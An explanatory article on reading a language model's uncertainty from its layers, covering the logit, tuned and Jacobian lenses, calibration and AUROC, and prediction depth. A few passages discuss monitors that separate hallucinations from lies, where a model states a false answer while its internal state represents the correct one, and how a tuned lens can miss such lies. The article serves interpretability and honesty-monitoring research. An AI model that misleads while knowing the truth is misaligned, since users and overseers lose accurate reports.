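# Reading a language model's uncertainty from how its representations change through the layers

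## How a language model builds a prediction layer by layer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of processing steps called layers and then score the candidates for the next token. Anyone who runs the model can record the intermediate results, and since about 2020 researchers have searched them for signs of whether the next word is reliable. Such signs would be useful because models write false statements as fluently as true ones.

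### From a text to a probability

The computation starts by replacing each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta whose vectors have 4,096 entries and pass through 32 layers. A layer does two jobs. Its attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward step (also called the MLP) works on the vector at one position alone. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds an update to it, so the state after layer ℓ is

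h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a is the attention update and m the feed-forward update. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. The stream does no computing of its own. Layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer has written stays there until a later layer cancels it. A hidden state is a snapshot of the stream for one token after one layer.

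After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in Llama-2-7B-chat. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Suppose only three words could follow "The capital of Australia is", with scores of 3 for Canberra, 2 for Sydney and 0 for Melbourne. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035.

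Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is the negative of the sum of each probability multiplied by its base-2 logarithm. The distribution over the three cities has an entropy of 1.03 bits. For comparison, entropy is 0 bits when one word has all the probability and 2 bits when four words are equally likely.

Because the stream is a sum, each token's score, or logit, is also a sum. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) writes it as one contribution per layer, for a given rescaling factor, so we can see which layers raised the score for Canberra and which lowered it. We can also apply the unembedding to a middle layer, either directly (the logit lens) or after a learned correction (the tuned lens). *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) calls the resulting sequence of distributions, one per layer, the prediction trajectory.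 The underlying sequence of hidden states is the hidden-state path.

Some newer designs no longer keep a single running sum. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) describes two alternatives to plain addition. Attention residuals build each layer's input as a weighted mix of earlier updates, and hyper-connections carry several parallel streams for every token. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large language models use a simplified form of hyper-connections. A method built for one stream needs some rule for combining the parallel streams in those models.

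### Same endpoint, different route

Methods that read uncertainty from the layers rest on the hypothesis that a model that knows an answer reaches it by a different path from a model that does not. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) point out that different paths can lead to similar endpoints. Suppose two runs both end with Canberra three points ahead of Sydney, which is a probability of 0.95 if no other word counts. In one run, Canberra's lead grows steadily over four checkpoints (0, 1, 2, 3). In the other, Sydney is ahead at the first three checkpoints (−2, −2, −1, 3). The final probability is the same in both runs, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

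Researchers often measure how far a middle layer's prediction is from the last layer's with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the entropy of the average of the two distributions minus the average of their entropies. Suppose a middle layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.9 and Canberra 0.1, and the last layer gives Sydney 0.1 and Canberra 0.9. The average is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the divergence is 0.53 bits. The divergence ranges from 0 bits for identical distributions to 1 bit for distributions with no words in common.

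Under a view called iterative inference, each layer of a language model makes a small correction to a provisional prediction. *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference* (Brothers, Tien and colleagues, 2024) found support for this view by having GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, complete 330 English idioms. The prediction typically moved closer to the correct last word through almost all the layers. This happened for the idioms the model got wrong as well as those it got right, so steady improvement alone doesn't show that the model knows the answer.

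Jiang and colleagues studied the guess more directly by comparing right and wrong answers about the same fact. They used facts that Llama-2-7B-chat gave correctly under one wording and missed under another. For example, it completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but when the prompt asked for Barrow's professional field as a question, it answered that the field was not clear. They then decoded the middle layers. At the layer where it did best, the correct word ranked first in 78 percent of the successful cases and 31 percent of the failed ones. Part of this gap arises because the correct word is also the model's output in the successful cases but not in the failed ones. A fairer comparison uses the word the model actually produced, which ranked first in 78 percent of cases with right answers and 68 percent of cases with wrong ones. The paths to right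 and wrong answers therefore still differ on average, but by 10 percentage points rather than 47.

### Four questions about one answer

The question "Does the model know?" combines several questions that a monitor has to keep separate: whether the next token is predictable, whether the answer is correct, whether the model has the knowledge, and whether its answer reflects that knowledge. The table gives five ways a model might respond when asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, though many people would say Sydney.

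| What happens | Token predictable? | Answer correct? | Knowledge held? | Reports what it holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model may open with "Canberra", "It" or "The", and names Canberra each time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bad training data taught it Sydney, and it answers Sydney | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| It picks Canberra from a handful of Australian cities | No | Yes | No | Nothing to report |
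| It answers Canberra to a plain question and Sydney to a reworded one | Either | Not the second time | Yes | Not the second time |
| It has instructions to mislead, and answers Sydney | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The model with bad training data and the model instructed to mislead produce the same word, possibly with the same probability. Nothing in the output distinguishes them, so any sign of the difference would have to be inside the models.

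The first row shows why a spread-out distribution doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge rather than from several answers or wordings being acceptable. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines it as the gap between the actual model's distribution and that of an ideal model with nothing left to learn. By this definition, the model that learned Sydney from bad data has high epistemic uncertainty but almost no entropy, so low entropy doesn't show that a model knows the answer. The definition is hard to apply in practice because nobody has the ideal model.

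Researchers also have to infer whether a model holds a fact, usually from its behaviour. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if the model gives the right answer under some rephrasing or change of settings, with no added hints. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested a similar distinction by intervening on models' hidden states. They divided the errors of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters into those where the model answered correctly under direct prompts and those where it consistently failed, then shifted these states towards factual answers. This removed up to 22 percent of the errors on facts the models held, but less than 8 percent of the others. The result is decent evidence that the two groups differ, though most errors in both remained.

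Simhi and colleagues call an error "dishonest" whenever it conflicts with information the model holds. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) limits dishonesty to knowingly giving false information. It compares a model's statement with its belief to measure honesty, and the belief with the truth to measure accuracy. The narrower use suits a monitor better, because a recall error and an attempt to mislead call for different responses. Here, a hallucination is a false statement that a model makes without any instruction or motive to mislead, and a lie is a false statement that it makes although its internal state represents the correct answer. The wrong answer to the reworded question in the table may fit both definitions, since the internal state may well represent Canberra there too, but it counts as a hallucination because there is no apparent instruction or motive to mislead.

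### Scoring a detector

An error detector gives each answer an uncertainty score. Calibration is one of two different properties we want from that score. A model is calibrated if, among 100 answers it gives with 80 percent confidence, about 80 are right. If only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 points. The result depends on which kind of confidence is measured. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes token probabilities, the confidence a model states in words, and behaviour such as hedging, and notes that a model can be well calibrated in one and badly in another.

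A detector should also score errors higher than correct answers. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random error gets a higher score than a random correct answer. Suppose a detector gives three correct answers scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and two errors scores of 0.4 and 0.9. The error has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of an error and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Assigning scores at random would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

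A calibrated score does not necessarily rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Eusebi and colleagues point out that a constant score equal to the model's accuracy is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold. For example, a model that is right 60 percent of the time could give every answer a score of 0.6.

The risk-coverage curve shows how much a system can reduce its errors by abstaining on the answers ranked least certain. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With the same five answers, a system that gives only the two answers ranked most certain has 40 percent coverage and no errors. At 60 percent coverage a third of its answers are wrong, at 80 percent a quarter, and at full coverage two in five. The area under the curve is the average risk over all five coverage levels, here 0.20,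 where lower is better. A perfect ranking of these answers would score 0.13 and a random one 0.40 on average. The random score equals the model's error rate, so the area allows a fair comparison of two detectors on one model but is poorly suited to comparing detectors across models of different accuracy.

### The number to beat

Every language model already provides one uncertainty score, the softmax probability of the chosen token. This score requires no extra computation or training data, and it often works well. Brothers and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.92 on their idioms from the last layer alone. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reviews evidence that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are typically calibrated on the next token. In a multiple-choice test, where the answer is a single letter, that is close to what a user wants. *Can Linear Probes Measure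 LLM Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the final probability as the baseline that its own layer-based method has to beat.

In open-ended text, a token's final probability reflects both doubt about the fact and freedom of wording. Brothers and colleagues concede that their score cannot separate the two or catch a confident error. The layers might add useful information in these cases. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict correctness from progressively richer information. On TriviaQA, adding hidden states to token probabilities raised the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.908 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 0.894 to 0.899 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both versions also used twenty sampled answers, which made it harder for the hidden states to improve the result. Still, a high AUROC for a method based on the path through the layers shows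 little without the final probability's AUROC on the same questions.

The main alternative to reading uncertainty from the layers is sampling, in which a system generates, say, ten answers to the same question and checks whether they agree. This handles differences in wording, since "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) explains that a single sample cannot do this because the probability of a meaning is spread over all its phrasings. But sampling takes more computation. After reading the question, a model needs about twenty forward passes (runs through all its layers) to write a twenty-token answer, and about two hundred to write ten of them. The system must then judge which answers mean the same thing.

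The hidden states already exist once the model has written its one answer. Reading them takes almost no extra computation, but decoding them takes more. In Llama-2-7B-chat, multiplying one hidden state by the unembedding matrix takes 131 million products, so decoding all 32 layers takes about 4 billion per token, compared with roughly 7 billion for the forward pass. That is still far less computation than generating nine more answers. Liang and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between extra sampling and supervision, since most detectors that read hidden states need labelled examples of right and wrong answers. The detectors also need access to the model's internals, which customers of a service that returns only text do not have.

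## Decoding a prediction from a middle layer

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. It works well on some models and badly on others, which is why Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens. The choice of lens affects any reading of uncertainty from the layers, because the prediction decoded from the same hidden states can appear to settle at an early layer with one lens and at a late layer with another.

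### The logit lens

To use the logit lens, run the model on a text and save the hidden state after each layer at the position of interest. Then put each saved state through the model's own final steps, where norm is the rescaling and W the unembedding:

LogitLens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ)))

At the last layer the lens should reproduce the model's output, which is a quick way to check the code.

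Belrose and colleagues point out that, at a middle layer, the lens gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. That prediction is informative only if the direction that represents "Canberra" at the last layer already represents it at the middle layer.

In GPT-2, this seems to be roughly true. Nostalgebraist decoded the intermediate layers of the 48-layer version as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers gave nonsense or words of the right grammatical type, and by the middle layers the model's final prediction usually ranked near the top. The intermediate predictions were often wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", one middle prediction was "million", the final prediction was a comma, and the actual text continued with "billion".

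The lens is not guaranteed to work. As nostalgebraist noted, a network could compute the same outputs even if every layer first rotated its vector, and the lens would then produce gibberish. This is less likely in a transformer because each layer adds to the stream, so the coordinates stay the same by default. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is usually part of training, also makes it less likely because it favours many small changes over a few big ones.

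Readings from the lens need careful interpretation even on GPT-2, because it shows, in nostalgebraist's words, "some of what is going on, not all of it". When a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the second "plasma" became the top prediction only in the last few layers, although the repetition was obvious from the input. The lens alone cannot show whether the model retrieved the word late or held it earlier in a form that the unembedding does not pick up.

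### Bias, echoes and drift

By 2021, nostalgebraist had found that the logit lens extracted little from GPT-Neo, a family of open models similar to GPT-3. Keeping the last layer's update in the calculation helped only partly. In an example from Belrose and colleagues, the lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

They traced part of the problem to bias. They averaged the lens's distribution over a large sample of text, did the same for the model's final distribution, and compared the two averages. An unbiased lens may be wrong about particular tokens, but it gives every word the right share overall. Their measure of the gap was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

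KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log₂(p(v) / q(v))

where p is the model's distribution, q is the lens's, and the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A lens would have a bias of 4 bits if it gave every word one-sixteenth of its proper share and put the rest of the probability on words the model never predicts. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different sizes, differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

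Bias of this size distorts how the readings change from layer to layer, as well as the individual readings. Suppose the lens gives "the" far too much probability at layer 10, whatever the text. The probability of "the" will then fall between layer 10 and the last layer on almost every question, even where the model's prediction has not changed. In Belrose and colleagues' betting analogy, anyone who knew the direction of the bias could expect to profit by betting against the early readings, so the readings cannot be the successive beliefs of a rational forecaster.

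On two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens often decoded the input token in more than half of the layers. After "The capital of Australia is", such a lens would show "is". Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found a similar pattern in the earliest layers of Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer. They attributed it to Mamba using the same matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens. However, sharing a matrix doesn't always have this effect, since GPT-2 also does so and its early layers almost never decoded to the input.

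Representational drift is a more general problem, in which the same information occupies different directions at different layers. Belrose and colleagues looked for it in Pythia 12B by comparing the layers' covariance matrices, which record how the entries of the hidden state vary together. Two entries with very large variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. After they removed these, the similarity between layers fell smoothly with the distance between them. The last layer often differed sharply from the layers just before it, which is a problem for a method that decodes every layer as if it were the last.

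### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects the hidden state before decoding it. Each layer has its own learned matrix A and learned vector b, which together form the layer's translator:

TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = LogitLens(A(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

The vector b adds the average change that the remaining layers make. Suppose a middle layer decodes to scores of 4 for "the", 3 for Canberra and 2 for Sydney, and the layers above lower the score of "the" by 3 points on average across all texts. The logit lens gives "the" a probability of 0.67 and Canberra 0.24. If b lowers the score of "the" by 3 points, the scores become 1, 3 and 2, and Canberra's probability rises to 0.67.

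The matrix A corrects for drift. For example, if hidden states had only two entries, the unembedding might use the first as the score for Canberra and the second as the score for Sydney. If a middle layer stores these scores in reverse order, the state (1, 3) gives Canberra the higher score, but the logit lens decodes it as Sydney. A matrix that swaps the two entries turns the state into (3, 1), which decodes to Canberra.

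For Llama-2-7B-chat, each matrix A would have about 17 million entries, while a separate unembedding for each layer would have 131 million. Belrose and colleagues found that learning separate unembeddings took considerably more training and often gave worse predictions.

Training starts with A as the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged, and b as zero, so the tuned lens starts out identical to the logit lens. The model stays frozen and processes ordinary text while an optimizer adjusts A and b to reduce KL(p‖q), where p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's distribution for the same token. The original recipe has 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, about 65 million tokens in total. Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of translators in under an hour on one machine with eight A40 graphics processors. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) followed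 the same recipe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Qwen3-8B.

The lens's target is the model's final prediction, so nobody has to label answers as right or wrong. Suppose the model that learned Sydney from bad data gives Sydney a probability of 0.9 and Canberra 0.1. The lens has zero loss if it decodes a middle layer as Sydney 0.9 and Canberra 0.1, but a loss of 2.5 bits if it swaps those probabilities, even though Canberra is the right answer.

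An advantage of this target is that the KL loss gives the translator no incentive to learn things from the hidden states that the model itself hasn't learned to use, whereas a classifier trained on true answers can learn them. But the target also means the tuned lens is not a truth detector. This is a particular drawback for monitoring honesty, because any lie in the training text would push the translator towards decoding the false answer rather than the correct one that the model represents.

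The correction fixed most of the measured faults. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. Paulo and colleagues also got better predictions with the tuned lens on Mamba and RWKV, two alternatives to the transformer, so the method does not depend on attention.

### Reusing a lens after fine-tuning

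Developers usually fine-tune a base model before releasing it, and a lens trained on the base model may still work on the fine-tuned one. To test this, Belrose and colleagues trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They then applied the LLaMA translators to Vicuna, using Vicuna's own unembedding. On general text, the transferred lens matched Vicuna's output slightly less well than the lens trained on Vicuna, with a KL divergence at most 0.3 bits per byte higher. On a set of assistant conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

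Papers from 2026 differ on whether to refit a lens after fine-tuning. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) fits one lens per base model and reuses it on the fine-tuned descendants. *Silent Dissent* (2026) refits its main lens on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma and uses the base-model lens only as a secondary check. Both use a newer type of lens, the Jacobian lens, but the same question about refitting applies. Refitting seems the better choice for a monitor because it takes little compute, and a 2023 result from one pair of models is weak evidence about later models with different fine-tuning.

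### Causal tests of the lens

A lens could predict the model's output well by relying on parts of the hidden state that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues tested for this with a method they call causal basis extraction. It finds the direction in the hidden state whose removal changes the tuned lens's output most, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. To remove a direction, they set the state's component along it to its average over a dataset, because setting it to zero could create a state unlike any that the model normally produces. A direction's influence is the average KL divergence between the lens's outputs before and after removal.

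They then removed the same directions from the model's own hidden states, ran the remaining layers, and measured the change in the final output. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the Spearman correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the directions ranked in the same order on both measures. They saw no directions that had a large influence on the lens but little on the model.

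Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens and the model respond in the same way to a change in the hidden state, using Pythia 160M. They replaced the part of the hidden state that lies along the ten most influential directions with the matching part from a different text, then compared how the lens's and the model's probabilities shifted. The shifts agreed more at later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

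These results are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on directions the model also uses, but they do not show that the model uses a direction for the word the lens displays. For example, a direction might represent that the sentence is about Australia, while the lens decodes it as "Canberra". The correlation of 0.89 also comes from averages over many texts in one small model, so it is weak evidence about any single answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls both lenses correlational for a similar reason: a decoded word is at most information recoverable from the hidden state, and the model may not use it.

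### Does the tuned lens run ahead of the model?

Training a translator to match the final output also risks showing an answer in the trajectory before the model has computed it. Suppose a middle layer represents Australia and the request for a capital, but the model has not yet retrieved Canberra. Those two features together predict Canberra in the training text, so the translator can reduce its loss by decoding Canberra from that layer.

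Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, applied the tuned lens and the logit lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt had the answer "red", which the model reached through the intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the layers. The logit lens showed only fragments of words before 58 percent, then "Mars" and later "red".

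Their own method, the Jacobian lens, showed "color", then Mars, then red. It replaces the learned translator with a matrix J of derivatives:

JacobianLens(h(ℓ)) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

J(ℓ) measures how much a tiny change in the hidden state at layer ℓ shifts the final hidden states at the same position and later ones. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. If J is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

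*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, explains why the two kinds of fitting behave differently. Regression, which the reviewer uses to model the tuned lens, finds what usually appears at the last layer when a concept is present in a middle layer, so it picks up anything that later layers tend to compute from that concept. The Jacobian measures the effect of increasing the concept slightly, by too little to trigger that further computation.

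Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably on all six, and the tuned lens did worst overall. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on two sets where the next token was just a full stop or a line break, which is a hard case for a lens trained to predict the next token. On questions with several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the corresponding direction given by either of the other lenses.

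The tuned lens applies an affine map (a matrix plus a vector b), which can produce a prediction the layer does not yet contain. A layer can hold the information needed for an answer before the model has combined it, and the matrix can do some of the combining. The vector b can even supply a prediction without using the hidden state. Oliver's Notes' *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens*, a web tutorial, is therefore too generous to the tuned lens when it argues that an affine map can only realign a prediction already in the layer.

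In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens seems to have predicted better than the logit lens only because of b, a constant that is the same for every input. When Gurnee and colleagues removed b, the tuned lens's output became almost identical to the logit lens's, so the matrix had almost no effect.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to four open models, including Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about 33 percent at the last layer. Later layers changed roughly 80 percent of those early predictions. They interpret this as the model guessing common words first and refining the guesses later. But a lens that can extract nothing useful from a hidden state would minimize its loss by outputting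 the model's average distribution, which also favours common words, so the early guesses may come from the lens rather than the model.

Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence for the middle layers. They copied hidden states from a sentiment task, where the answer is "positive" or "negative", into Pythia-6.9B while it answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they copied the states at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied them at a later layer. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked the valid options at the top. So on this task the tuned lens tracked a real change in the model, although it was a change in the type of answer and not in which answer was correct.

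If a tuned-lens trajectory settles on Canberra at layer 15, the safest interpretation is that Canberra can be predicted from the hidden state at that layer. The model itself may not settle on that answer until a later layer.

### Choosing a lens

| Lens | What fitting requires | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | A quick look at the later layers | Noisy and biased in early layers, and fails on some models |
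| Tuned lens | About 65 million tokens of text | Predicting the model's output from any layer | May show an answer before the model computes it |
| Jacobian lens | Derivatives averaged over 10 to 1,000 short texts | Finding intermediate concepts | Poor match to the model's output |

Methods that measure how quickly a prediction approaches the final answer should generally use the tuned lens, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's output best at every depth in the comparison by Gurnee and colleagues. The Jacobian lens matched it worst through most of the layers, behind even the logit lens. The Jacobian and logit lenses are better for finding a correct answer that the model represents but does not give. All three decode single tokens, so a long name may appear only as a fragment. Repeating an analysis with the logit lens is also useful, since a pattern that appears only with a trained translator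 may come from the translator.

The choice between the logit lens and a tuned lens sometimes makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can help explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 prompts and found no sign that the choice had much effect on its results. The check was small, with only one training run per lens.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used lenses to choose a layer for steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state to change the model's output. On one set of geography questions, the tuned lens raised the score for decoding layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B from 0.26 to 0.70, but it was worse than the logit lens for choosing where to steer. The logit lens picked the best layer or one nearly as good for four of five types of task, and the tuned lens did so for only one. On analogies, steering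 at the tuned lens's chosen layer had 8 percent of the best achievable effect. The paper's explanation is that steering acts directly on the coordinates that the logit lens decodes, without the translator that the tuned lens adds.

Decoding is harder for images. *LatentLens* (2026) decoded language models' hidden states for parts of an image, using four combinations of language model and image encoder. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens raised the share of interpretable results by 1.8 percentage points on one combination and lowered it on the other three. On one of those three, the share was 31 to 44 points lower in layers 24 to 31.

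The evidence on the Jacobian lens also varies by model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicates the Anthropic paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failure on the much older GPT-2. Researchers are still modifying the method. For example, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and averages the derivatives separately for each cluster.

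The limit on model size comes mostly from software. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), existing logit-lens tools typically run on a single graphics processor or decode in several passes, which in practice restricts them to models below about 10 billion parameters. The experiments on Claude show that the lenses themselves have no such limit.

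## Measuring when the prediction settles, and whether late means unsure

The simplest measure to take from a prediction trajectory is the layer at which the prediction settles. This layer could reveal uncertainty that the final probability misses if predictions settled early on questions the model can answer and kept changing on those it can't. In experiments, wrong answers tend to settle later than right ones, but only slightly, and the layer also depends on things unrelated to uncertainty, such as how common the word is.

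### Two definitions of settling

Prediction depth is the layer after which the model's top prediction no longer changes. One can find it by decoding every layer and working backwards from the last until the top word differs from the final choice. The prediction depth is one layer later. On a multiple-choice question, comparing the scores of the answer letters is enough. The measure doesn't require knowing the right answer, because it compares each layer with the model's own final choice.

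The alternative is to compare the whole distribution at each layer with the last layer's, and find the first layer from which the difference, measured for example by Jensen-Shannon divergence, stays within some threshold. This also detects changes in confidence that don't change the top word.

The table shows two invented answers from an eight-layer model in which only Canberra and Sydney have any probability.

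| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady answer: probability of Canberra | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Steady answer: divergence from layer 8 (bits) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Late flip: probability of Canberra | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Late flip: divergence from layer 8 (bits) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

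Both answers end with Canberra at 0.90. In the steady answer, Canberra leads from layer 3 onwards, so the prediction depth is 3. The prediction settles at layer 4 by the divergence measure with a threshold of 0.05 bits. In the late flip, Sydney leads from layer 3 to layer 6, and both measures give layer 7.

We require the distribution to stay close because the late flip comes within 0.03 bits of its final distribution at layer 2 and then moves away again. If we used the first close layer instead, the late flip would appear to settle at layer 2, before the steady answer does.

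Both definitions need the last layer's output, so a rule for stopping early can't use them. Errors in the lens also affect the measured depth. A tuned lens, for example, may show a prediction before the model has computed it, so depths measured with different lenses are not comparable.

### Depth as difficulty

Prediction depth comes from research on image classifiers. These have no vocabulary to decode hidden states into, so Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, found the 30 training images with the most similar hidden states at each layer and took a vote of their labels. An image's prediction depth was the first layer where the vote matched the network's final label and continued to match it at every later layer. Predictions tended to settle late for images that looked confusing or were mislabeled.

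They then trained 250 copies of a network, each on a different random 90 percent of the data, and recorded each image's depth in the copies that had not trained on it. The copies nearly always agreed on the label when the prediction settled early, but often disagreed when it settled late. Early predictions were also more accurate on average, though on some images the copies settled early on the same wrong label. Depth therefore measured how much a prediction varied between training runs, and only indirectly whether it was right. Similarly, a language model that learned the answer "Sydney" from bad data could settle on it early.

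Belrose and colleagues applied the idea to language models with the tuned lens. They used 143 versions of Pythia 12B saved during training, and counted a question as learned at the step after which the model's top answer stopped changing. They compared this step with the question's prediction depth in the finished model. The Spearman correlation was positive on all eleven tasks they reported, with a median of 0.53. It ranged from 0.156 on RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, to 0.660 on PiQA, which tests physical common sense.

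These correlations are fairly strong for such a simple measure, but they depend on the lens, and the wrong lens can reverse the conclusion. With the logit lens, the correlation was lower on eight of the eleven tasks and negative on two, reaching −0.340 on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing.

The correlations also don't show whether the late answers are wrong, because a question counts as learned once the answer stops changing, even if it is wrong. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, the correlation was 0.498 even though Pythia 12B got only 21.4 percent right, which is worse than guessing.

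### Do wrong answers settle later?

Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, tested the link between when a prediction settles and whether it is wrong. They used five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. They treated a wrong answer as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. At each layer, they decoded the hidden state with a tuned lens and turned the scores of the answer letters into probabilities. They then averaged the trajectory of the chosen letter's probability through the layers, separately for right and wrong answers.

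The average trajectories for right and wrong answers had much the same shape. In both, the probability of the chosen letter jumped abruptly at about the same layers. After the jump, the average for wrong answers stayed somewhat lower. A user could see that difference in the final probability without looking at the middle layers.

For individual questions, the researchers correlated prediction depth with whether the answer was wrong. They did this for 85 combinations of model and question set, counting different versions of a dataset separately. According to the paper's text, 97 percent of the correlations are positive and 80 percent are below 0.3, but in its table 81 of the 85 (95 percent) are positive and 58 (68 percent) are below 0.3. The average in the table is 0.23, and the highest is 0.484, for Mistral-7B-Instruct on science questions.

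A correlation of 0.23 is too weak to make a good detector. It would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.63 if half the answers were wrong and the depths of right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width. Under the same assumptions, the best of the 85 would reach only about 0.78.

Kim and colleagues conclude that predictions settle at layers "largely independent" of uncertainty. This fits the average trajectories but is a bit too strong for individual questions, since 81 positive correlations out of 85 would be very surprising if there were no link. The link is probably real but small, and they did not test whether depth adds information beyond the final probability.

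They also tested whether the link was stronger where the model performed better. For each dataset, they plotted the average gap in depth between wrong and right answers against the model's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. On four-option questions, 70 percent accuracy is a kappa of 0.6. The gap was larger on datasets where the model did better, but the trend was statistically significant for only two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct came close (p = 0.06). This is weak support for the idea that depth will reveal uncertainty in more capable models, especially since the two larger models in the study showed no significant trend.

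The multiple-choice format might partly hide the link between late settling and uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B first moved the valid options to the top of its ranking, usually in the first half of the layers, and then chose between them in the second half. If a model can only turn its answer into a letter at a certain stage, the letter will settle at that stage whether the question was easy or hard.

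The format can also make particular answers look doubtful. When Pythia-6.9B classified the sentiment of a text, its lens on average favoured "positive" through nearly all the layers. A "negative" answer would therefore have a high prediction depth even if the text was obviously negative. Anyone using depth on questions with fixed options should compare right and wrong answers that use the same option.

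### Common words, long names and late adjustments

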